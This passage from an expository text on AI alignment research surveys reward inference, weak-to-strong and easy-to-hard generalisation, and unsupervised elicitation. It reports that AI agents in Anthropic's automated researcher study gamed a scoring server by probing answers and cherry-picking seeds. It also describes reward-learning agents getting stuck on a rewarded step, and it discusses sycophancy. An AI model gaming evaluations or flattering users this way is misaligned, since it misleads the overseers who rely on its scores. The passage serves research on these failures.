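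People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that goals are unknowable. To agree, people must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. These can't come from observing behaviour alone. A machine that infers goals needs such assumptions too, so it is important to know how accurate they have to be.

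### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate studied a learner that assumes one model of human choice while the person follows another. They measured the error in the inferred reward as a distance from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred and true rewards rank all possible policies in the same order. At 1, they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 they are practically unrelated.

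A wrong β does no harm on this scale, as in the soup example, but a wrong *discount rate* can do a lot of harm. The discount rate is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's rate differs at all from the person's, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

Behaviour never determines a reward completely, even when the person is perfectly rational. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that moving reward between earlier and later steps can leave the person's behaviour unchanged. Suppose someone can go straight to their destination or stop at a shop first, and we alter the reward by adding 900 points for reaching the shop and subtracting 1,000 for travelling on from it. With a discount rate of 0.9, the changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. If a learner assumes that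 rate, both rewards fit the behaviour equally well, and it may infer either. But if the person's real rate is 0.91, the altered reward makes the stop 10 points worse, which is enough to reverse a close decision to stop. Scaling up both changes far enough would reverse any decision to stop.

Mistakes about how the world works have a similar effect. Suppose a learner believes a floor is slippery, so that a step to the right ends in the square on the right or in one of the two squares diagonal to it, with equal probability. One possible goal gives 1 point for each of the three squares. Another gives −1 for the square on the right and 2 for each of the others. Both average 1 point, so both explain why someone steps right. The floor is actually dry, so the step always ends in the square on the right, which scores −1 under the second goal.

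Small errors in observing behaviour can also matter. A person who picks soup 50.1% of the time slightly prefers it, but an observer who estimates 49.9% will infer the opposite. This mistake is fairly harmless because the person hardly cares. But Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if we rule out such faint preferences by fixing the overall size of the reward. This holds for any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including the noisy-choice model.

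These results describe the worst case. They show that some badly wrong goal fits the data, but a learner might never choose it. A goal that adds 900 points at a shop and takes away 1,000 on leaving is odd, and developers could exclude goals like it in advance. But they would have to be sure that they hadn't excluded the true goal. By contrast, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the learned reward carries over to new settings about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. It reaches this conclusion by assuming that the expert acts exactly as someone with a slightly different goal would. That assumption fits a person who is a little confused about the task, but may not fit someone with a systematic bias.

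### Means mistaken for ends

Some errors in modelling how people choose are easy to make and affect methods developers already use. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, and choosing vegetables for her health isn't a mistake.

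Standard reward learning tends to get this wrong because it assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each. In practice, people also consider where each clip is heading and favour the one that has made more progress. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the reward learned from unlimited data equals the expected future benefit of each situation, plus a constant. The system therefore learns to treat being on the way to a goal as valuable in itself.

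That can be disastrous, even though it encourages progress, as a small example in the paper shows. Suppose an agent waits 100 days on average for an opportunity, then has one unpleasant day on which it loses 1 point, then one day worth 100 points, and then waits again. A full cycle lasts about 102 days and earns 99 points, or 0.97 a day. Now suppose the learned reward gives the unpleasant day 5 points, because people rightly saw it as progress. If the agent can repeat that day indefinitely, it earns 5 points a day by the learned reward, compared with 1.03 for completing the cycle. It therefore keeps repeating the unpleasant day and earns −1 a day by the true reward, the worst possible result.

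Something like this happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients practise resisting a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If the therapist receives a learned reward for each short success, and none once a cured patient leaves, it gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The provider would presumably notice and correct this. But on a task that nobody can judge well, an agent stuck on a useful-looking step could appear to be making steady progress.

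The theorem about the disaster covers only the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other settings where the real goal is hard to reach often and a valuable step towards it is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself. They haven't proved this, and they acknowledge that their formal definition of mixing means with ends is probably too strict for real settings.

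Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a possible remedy from earlier work with Marklund. The system scores each clip by the reward earned within it plus the value of the situation at its end, and learns the two quantities separately. This assumes that people judge clips by that sum. The separation would also have to be very good, because in the example even slight mixing of the two quantities is enough to trap the agent.

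### Adding assumptions about human mistakes

The theorem about planners and rewards shows that inference is impossible without assumptions, so much of the work in this field adds plausible ones. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Limited foresight then explains why someone walks into a dead end and turns back, and the failed attempt is still evidence of where they were going. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) similarly allows for limits on attention.

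Researchers can also estimate goals and failings together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing repeated games, with separate quantities for occasional lapses, a tendency to repeat the last action and the precision of each decision. If the data leave it unclear whether a choice came from a preference or a habit, the estimates reflect that uncertainty. All these methods need a roughly complete list of failings. If the list includes lapses and repetition but not forgetting leap years, the system will again treat the forgetting as a preference.

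Developers could fill in the list by watching people in situations where the goal is already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a tennis player serving. Researchers can safely assume that the server wants to win, so they can treat the reward as known and infer the server's beliefs. Similarly, a developer could give the reviewer programs with planted faults, discover the blind spot for leap years and correct for it elsewhere. This method assumes that people make the same mistakes on tasks where their goals are unknown, and it can't reveal a blind spot that everyone shares.

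### Evidence from several kinds of behaviour

A person's reactions in one setting may reveal what their choices in another leave ambiguous. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show both cases in *From Observation to Intervention*. They imagine a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns from the results, while an AI system sees only the picks. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes a fifth of its failures for successes, so it appears to succeed 60% of the time. If the other options also appear equally successful to both users, an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time will behave in exactly the same way, and the system can only guess which user it is watching.

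The system can learn more by interfering. If it makes the favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on that option, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures distinguishes the two users with as little error as desired, provided the biased user is confident enough at the start. This test doesn't work for a user who mistakes some successes for failures but sees failures correctly, because a forced failure looks the same to that user as to an unbiased one.

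The test works because the system has only two candidates and knows what form the bias would take. The system also has to control what happens to the user, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for medical treatment. The test still could not tell the three versions of Alice apart, because they behave the same way in every situation, including any that an experimenter might create.

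Evidence about a person's reasoning could distinguish between goals that lead to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have read his confidence as a sign that he will. The two goals are exact opposites but lead to the same move. Someone who could see her reasoning would find a calculation about cards in one case and a judgement about Bob in the other. This assumes that the observer can tell what each part of her thinking refers to, which is an unsolved problem for brains.

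### What language models know about people

In 2015 Christiano wrote about systems that would have to learn about people from their actions. Today's language models are also trained on an enormous number of apologies, regrets, arguments and works of psychology, in which people describe what they wanted and where they went wrong. Such a model would immediately reject the anti-rational coffee lover as implausible, and would guess that a reviewer who passes programs with leap-year faults has overlooked them. It has presumably learned many of the normative assumptions that people share, without anyone having to write them down.

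This reply is strong for everyday mistakes, and it makes the claim that any goal fits any behaviour matter less in practice. It doesn't refute the theorem, because it still needs assumptions, which it takes from what people have written about mistakes, and those writings may not be a sound guide. People often fail to see their own biases, and psychologists discovered many common ones only recently, so a mistake that nobody has yet recognised will appear in the text as good sense. Where cultures or individuals disagree about what is reasonable, predicting people well doesn't determine which standard the model should use.

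The reply also assumes that the model acts on this knowledge, and training on the reviewer's approval can teach it not to.

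## Training on easy cases or from weaker supervisors

A language model that has read thousands of explanations of date bugs may already know what a leap-year fault is and only need to learn from a reviewer that its task is to find faults. If so, the training signal doesn't have to cover every case or always be right, as long as it directs the model towards something it can already do.

Researchers have tested this hope with two designs. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, people label only the cases they can judge, and the labels are correct. The vault's owner relied on this when training the reporter on plans that people could follow. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker supervisor labels the real task, including the hard cases, and gets some of them wrong. The model can then score higher by copying the supervisor's mistakes, as it could with the reviewer who forgot about leap years.

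### Correct labels on easy cases

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested language models on hard questions after training them on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

supervision gap recovered = (accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

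If a model gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 68% after training on easy questions and 70% after training on hard ones, then training on easy questions achieves 18 of the 20 percentage points of improvement, or 90%. In tests on school science, college science and mathematics, trivia and arithmetic word problems, this share was usually between 70% and 100%.

Some of these models saw only ten easy examples, placed in the prompt. Ten school questions are too few to teach college physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. Easy examples can even work better than hard ones when the hard ones are difficult to label. In one test on college questions, easy training data with 10% wrong labels produced a more accurate model than hard data with 20% wrong labels.

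The benefit shrank as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science and mathematics questions, examples from 8th-grade science recovered 74% of the gap, and examples from 3rd-grade science recovered 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks to estimate how hard each question is for language models. Their formula matches Bradley-Terry, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two rewards. They then sorted each benchmark into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped mainly on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far enough apart, it could leave a model less accurate than before.

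Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found almost no correlation between most human measures of difficulty, such as grade level, and difficulty for models. The increase in difficulty from school to college questions may therefore be smaller for a model than it appears. But human difficulty determines which cases people can label, so the measures Hase and colleagues used are more relevant to the practical problem of supervision.

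The choice of difficulty measure can't explain everything, because easy-to-hard training has also failed when difficulty was measured by how hard people find the problems. OpenAI researchers trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy and tested them on puzzles rated above 2000, which are hard even for strong players. The models did about as well as they had without this training, or slightly worse.

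The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to reproduce example answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), Qwen models trained on small graph problems improved on larger ones under every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a reinforcement learning method worked best. The larger problems differed from the small ones mainly in size, so the result may not apply to problems that are hard for other reasons.

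### Flawed labels from a weaker model

The OpenAI chess test was a side experiment in the work that introduced weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model to stand in for a human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. To find out what the student could have achieved, they trained another copy of it on correct labels. They compared the three results using a measure called *performance gap recovered*:

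performance gap recovered = (student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate, the student trained on its labels reaches 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels reaches 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points over its teacher, so the performance gap recovered is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means that it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

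The measure leaves out how well the student would do without training. If the student in this example already scores 80% with a simple prompt, training on the weak labels has made it worse, yet the measure is still 0.5. For this reason, Hase and colleagues preferred to use the untrained model's score as the baseline.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

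| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
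| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies |

Training was least successful on the preference task, which is closest to how developers train chatbots. The improvement there was about 10 to 20 percentage points.

The confidence method replaces each weak label with a weighted average of that label and the student's own answer, after rounding the student's answer to yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives a 70% probability that a statement is true and the student gives 20%, which rounds to "no". If the student's answer has a weight of 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 18%. The student learns to answer "no" slightly more firmly, even though its teacher favoured "yes". With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median gap recovered on the language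 benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it reinforces the student's existing answers, so it helps only where the student is more reliable than its teacher.

### Why a student may leave out its teacher's errors

These results are consistent with the theorem that every optimal system simulates an evaluator whose mistakes it can learn. Friedl and colleagues proved the theorem for systems that earn the highest possible reward, and a student that beats its teacher is not optimal by that standard. A student that matched every weak label would have exactly its teacher's accuracy, and Burns and colleagues expected plain training to produce such a student if the data were unlimited.

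One reason a student falls short of perfect imitation is that it can't represent some of the errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked this out for linear students, which predict by adding up weighted features. In their main case, a teacher's squared error has a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student copies the part it can represent and drops the rest. It also has some error of its own, which would remain even with correct labels. This gives

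student's error = copied part of the teacher's error + student's own error

The student is more accurate than its teacher if the part of the teacher's error it drops is larger than the error it adds. Li and Cai give an example in which teachers with the same average error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6. These figures would arise if the teacher's error had parts of 4 and 1 and the student added an error of 2. A student that drops the larger part has an error of 1 + 2 = 3, and one that drops the smaller part has an error of 4 + 2 = 6. The teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how accurate its student will be.

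This explanation becomes less reassuring as students become more capable, because they can represent more kinds of error. A large language model can certainly represent a reviewer's tendency to forget leap years. Yet Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students. They suggest that large pre-trained models have trouble fitting the errors of small ones, at least with limited data.

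Limited data alone can prevent a student from copying its teacher exactly. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student has the same capacity as its teacher and is trained to convergence with the same learning rule. It has only a finite number of labelled examples to learn from, so its solution can't vary in enough directions to reproduce the teacher. Under the right conditions, this restriction removes some of the teacher's error.

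Pre-training, the initial training of a model on a large body of text, also seems to matter. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting in which pre-training starts the student near the correct concept. Training on weak labels then moves the student closer, but the teacher's bias limits how close it can get.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pre-training. Early versions did not beat their weak teachers, but later ones did, and the improvement then levelled off. This supports the idea that weak labels draw out knowledge instead of supplying it, and it means the method can't do much for a task the student doesn't yet understand.

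### When the advantage disappears

If students beat their teachers because they haven't finished copying them, longer training should reduce the advantage. Burns and colleagues observed this on the preference task when the student was much larger than its teacher. The student's accuracy rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required correct labels.

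In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical study of small image-recognition networks. When data were plentiful, the student corrected some of its teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. When data were scarce, the student memorised noise in the examples, which was either harmless or prevented it from beating its teacher, depending on how much data it had.

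The kind of error also matters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If evaluators reward flattery, a simple rule such as "agree with the user" lowers the training loss on many examples, so training strongly favours it. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), wrong labels that a weak teacher gives confidently can destabilise a student's training when the cases differ from those the teacher learned from. A filter based on the teacher's confidence would keep these labels. The paper proposes learning when to trust the teacher.

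A teacher may also rely on a misleading clue. For example, if most cows in its training photographs stand on grass, it may use the grass to recognise them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies how a student is affected by the share of unusual cases, such as cows on beaches, in each model's training data. The student reliably improves on its teacher when the two shares are equal, and it gains more when the models represent the examples differently. It may gain less when the shares differ.

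Developers may be unable to tell whether training a student model on a weaker teacher's labels has worked. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the inputs, the teacher's labels and the trained student are identical, and only the truth differs. In both, the student drops one component of the teacher's labels because it can't represent it. If that component is correct, the student's squared error is 1 higher than the teacher's, and if it is a mistake, the student's error is 3 lower. Developers can't distinguish the two situations with any amount of unlabelled data.

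Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can be enough to answer the question. This helps when correct labels are expensive, but not when nobody can produce them.

### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an attempt to have AI agents improve weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion, as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The researchers reserved two other tasks, checking mathematical answers and computer code, to test whether the resulting methods worked beyond the main task.

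Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training the student on all the weak labels, training it on only the confident ones, using the student's own untrained judgements, and teaching it to write critiques that would help the teacher. Their best result recovered 0.23 of the performance gap.

The researchers then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment, but the agents shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000. The human figure is a modest benchmark because the researchers only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent their own.

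Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents also made less progress when they had to follow a fixed workflow, because they could not try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

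Many of the agents' methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which weak labels to believe. One of them, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines that with the student's initial opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A, and on examples like this one it is right 60% of the time whichever reply is better. The student's initial opinion gives A only a 20% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

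(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

The student therefore trains on a label that favours B, although its teacher chose A. After the student is trained, the method uses its improved predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and repeats the process.

Another method, which scored 0.75, discards the half of the examples whose labels fit worst with how the student groups similar cases. A third, which scored 0.68, trains first on the labels the teacher was most confident about and then on the full set.

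The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

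Even without cheating, the unlimited submissions let the agents tune their methods to the test questions, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works on new questions. The tests on other tasks are better evidence, because the researchers adjusted settings but did not change the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, where the human result was about half as high. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at checking code. That method relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code.

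The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which replies people found helpful. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues say it was the one based on Bayes' rule, which had scored 0.78. Sonnet's initial judgments of the replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those judgments badly, because they only had the model choose between the letters A and B without reasoning first.

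The study shows that AI agents can make rapid progress on this problem when a server holding the correct answers scores each attempt. Anthropic hopes the resulting methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzier research. No such server exists for that research, so methods found on tasks with known answers would have to carry over to it.

### Whether people resemble weak teachers

In these experiments, the weak supervisor is a small model whose mistakes come from limited ability. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be much easier for a student to copy. Language models are trained extensively to predict what people will say, but have no comparable training in predicting the errors of a half-billion-parameter model. A student that ignores a small model's errors could still become an evaluation simulator when its teacher is a person.

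The small teachers also have an advantage that people may lack, because Burns and colleagues trained them on correct labels for the same task. Their mistakes are the ones that remained after that training. Someone judging whether an AI system is safe has never had correct answers to learn from, and their mistakes may come from misunderstanding what the evidence means.

Another difference is that the student's training text may already include good answers to questions like those in the benchmark, because people have discussed similar material online. Knowledge beyond human ability wouldn't appear in the training text in this way and could be harder to draw out.

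Burns and colleagues tested this concern with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. The teacher, AlexNet, is an older image classifier and was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so AlexNet's labels recovered about 42% of the gap between the teacher and the correctly trained student. This shows that a student can beat its teacher without having seen labels beforehand. But people can easily see what is in a photograph, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack.

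Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a student would work as a reward model, because a policy trained against it may exploit its remaining mistakes. Burns and colleagues left testing this to future work. They also suggested having 3rd graders supervise strong models, to see whether human errors have the same effect as small models' errors.

### When nobody can grade the real task

Using AI systems for alignment research raises a further difficulty for both designs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls the work that developers want done the *true task*, and the easier work they train on the *training proxy*. In its example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and developers can check those predictions by running the tests.

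Practice on the proxy may help, since a system that accurately predicts the results of existing tests may have learned a lot about what makes models behave honestly. But if those tests detect dishonesty only in models that don't realise they are being tested, a system could improve from 60% to 90% accuracy at predicting the results and still design experiments with the same flaw. Its score on the proxy would not reveal this, and the developers can't grade the experiments themselves, because that is the task they needed help with.

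The argument for relying on a proxy needs three things to be true:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. This relationship still holds when the system moves from training to real use.
3. The system continues to perform well after that move.

The paper treats the last two as smaller concerns because developers can keep training the system on cases from real use. But continued training doesn't establish the first, since the new cases also lack reliable grades.

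The paper gives two ways to justify a proxy. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict when a skill will carry over, without measuring it. The studies of weak-to-strong training are a step towards this, but they mostly cover simple models and tasks with known answers. Alternatively, researchers could find a better way to grade the true task. They could then train on that grade directly, or train mostly on a proxy, which might take fewer resources, and use the better grade to check the result.

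Developers could also keep a record of which proxies have worked. The paper suggests training systems on different proxies and comparing them on research problems that scientists have already solved. If one proxy repeatedly led to better research, developers would have a good reason to prefer it, but these tests can't cover problems that experts still misjudge.

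## Drawing on what the model already knows

Many of the successful methods in Anthropic's automated search overrode the weak teacher's labels when they conflicted with the student's own predictions. *Unsupervised elicitation* goes further by using no outside labels. If a language model can already recognise leap-year faults, developers could train it on its own verdicts, which would keep the reviewer's blind spot out of the training data. But a model's first guesses are often poor, and without outside labels, developers need some other sign that a set of verdicts is right. The two best-known methods look for verdicts that are consistent with one another.

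### Statements in opposite pairs

Collin Burns and three co-authors introduced *contrast-consistent search* in 2022. The method uses a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Developers write each claim in two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". For the claim that 17 × 3 = 51, the "Yes" version is the true one. The method searches the activations for a pattern that separates true versions from false ones, without labels showing which are which.

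The most obvious difference between the two versions is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions. It then fits a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the remaining numbers into a probability that a version is true. If this probability is p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version, the loss is

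(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence. Without it, a probe that gave 50% to everything would have a loss of zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method did better than asking the model directly on ten varied datasets. But a low loss is weak evidence that the probe has found the truth. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 1,000 claims and calls the "Yes" version true on heads and the "No" version true on tails. All 2^1,000 possible sets of labels have a loss of zero. The probe settles on one pattern only because some patterns are easier to read from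 the activations than others, and truth may not be the easiest. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that when a prompt described a character's opinion, the probe could end up detecting whether a claim agreed with that character.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed *internal coherence maximisation*, which also requires the labels to predict one another. One of their examples uses the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Someone who sees that the first is marked true can guess that the second is too, because both follow from the same idea of harmlessness. The method gives a set of labels the score

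α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − number of contradictions

where the probabilities come from the language model and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% probability after seeing the other three, the sum is −0.42. If it can only guess, the sum is −2.77. A contradiction occurs when, for example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem are both marked true. The score has to penalise contradictions because marking everything true would make every label easy to predict.

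Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Choose another example, favouring unlabelled ones that could contradict an existing label. Examples that already have a label can also come up again, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Show the model the other labelled examples and give this one the label the model finds most probable.
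4. If that creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the conflicting pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

The last step, which sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, lets the search escape from a poor start. With the settings Wen and colleagues used, a change that lowers the score by 2 points has an 82% chance of being kept at the first iteration and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. The search needed only two to four iterations per label on average. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label when it compared chatbot replies, but rarely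 did so when it judged factual claims.

### Results on tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models, which are language models from Meta, on labels from this search and compared them with models trained on outside labels:

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
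| Is this answer true? (questions that attract common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

The outside labels were correct answers on every task except the comparison of replies, where one human annotator supplied each label. The test answers for that task were majority votes of four people. The figures for contrast-consistent search are biased upward because the researchers reported the best result from any layer of the model.

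The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the runs using files that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on another model. The models might also have seen the benchmark answers during pre-training, though they often scored close to chance when the researchers simply asked them the questions.

The blog task comes closest to the situation the method is meant for. The five people Wen and colleagues recruited to make the same judgements were right 60% of the time on the test posts. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, so it found something in the writing that the annotators missed. The researchers could measure this because the bloggers had reported their own gender. The task with common misconceptions is encouraging for a different reason: popular belief is a coherent alternative to the truth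 there, but the model's labels mostly followed the truth. However, people have published many corrections of those misconceptions, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a mistake that nobody has yet recognised.

The method also produced a usable chatbot. Wen and colleagues had an untuned version of Claude Sonnet 4 label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels and used that model to train an assistant. They compared it with one trained in the same way on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. Scored by another Anthropic reward model, the two were about equal on average, with the first ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. A different measure of quality might not rate them equally.

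Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and generated pairs in which only one poem did. The instructions asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Unsupervised methods can only draw out concepts that are already *salient* (prominent) in the model, so they can't replace people on matters of personal taste, where the right answer is whatever the evaluator prefers.

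### Why a coherent set of answers may be false

The poem task shows what happens when the intended concept isn't salient. The outcome could be more dangerous if a different concept is salient and the model uses that one to label everything.

The owner of the vault watches the diamond through a camera that a thief has fooled. The owner believes that the diamond is on its pedestal, that nobody has taken it and that the alarm had no reason to ring. These beliefs are false but consistent with one another, and a model that has learned how people think could predict any one of them from the others. The human simulator's answers could therefore score as well as honest ones for consistency and predictability. So could answers based on a political party's outlook, or on nineteenth-century physics with its aether.

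Wen and colleagues argue that requiring labels to predict one another overcomes the weakness of contrast-consistent search. This requirement rules out labels from coin tosses, because nobody can predict one toss from the others, but it still allows labels that follow a false point of view the model knows well. The method will find the true labels only if truth is more salient to the model than any competing point of view, and researchers have to test whether it is.

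Canavan and colleagues set up such contests using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They replaced internal coherence maximisation with *bootstrapped prompting*, which takes less compute and which earlier work had found to produce labels of about the same accuracy. The model labels some examples, then labels more with those earlier labels in its prompt, over several rounds. They also tested contrast-consistent search, several other probes, and an easy-to-hard method that trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

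In one test, the model had to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. Adding a sentence to the prompt in which a professor endorsed a randomly chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The likely reason is that an authority's opinion is much more salient to the model than punctuation.

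The researchers also used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement had two uncorrelated labels, one for whether it was accurate and one for whether it leaned left or right. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method labelled the statements by political leaning. When it was about accuracy, every method except some combinations of many probes still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. The researchers also tried to identify sexually explicit comments from a news site, but most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting avoided this mistake, although it had failed on the political statements.

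A reader can easily see when a set of labels follows political leaning. It would be much harder to notice that the labels followed "what an expert would conclude" rather than the truth, because the two would give the same labels in most cases.

### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Imbalanced data is another difficulty, besides salience. Most benchmarks contain about as many true claims as false ones, but real data may not. A company looking for malicious code, for example, will mostly have harmless code to train on.

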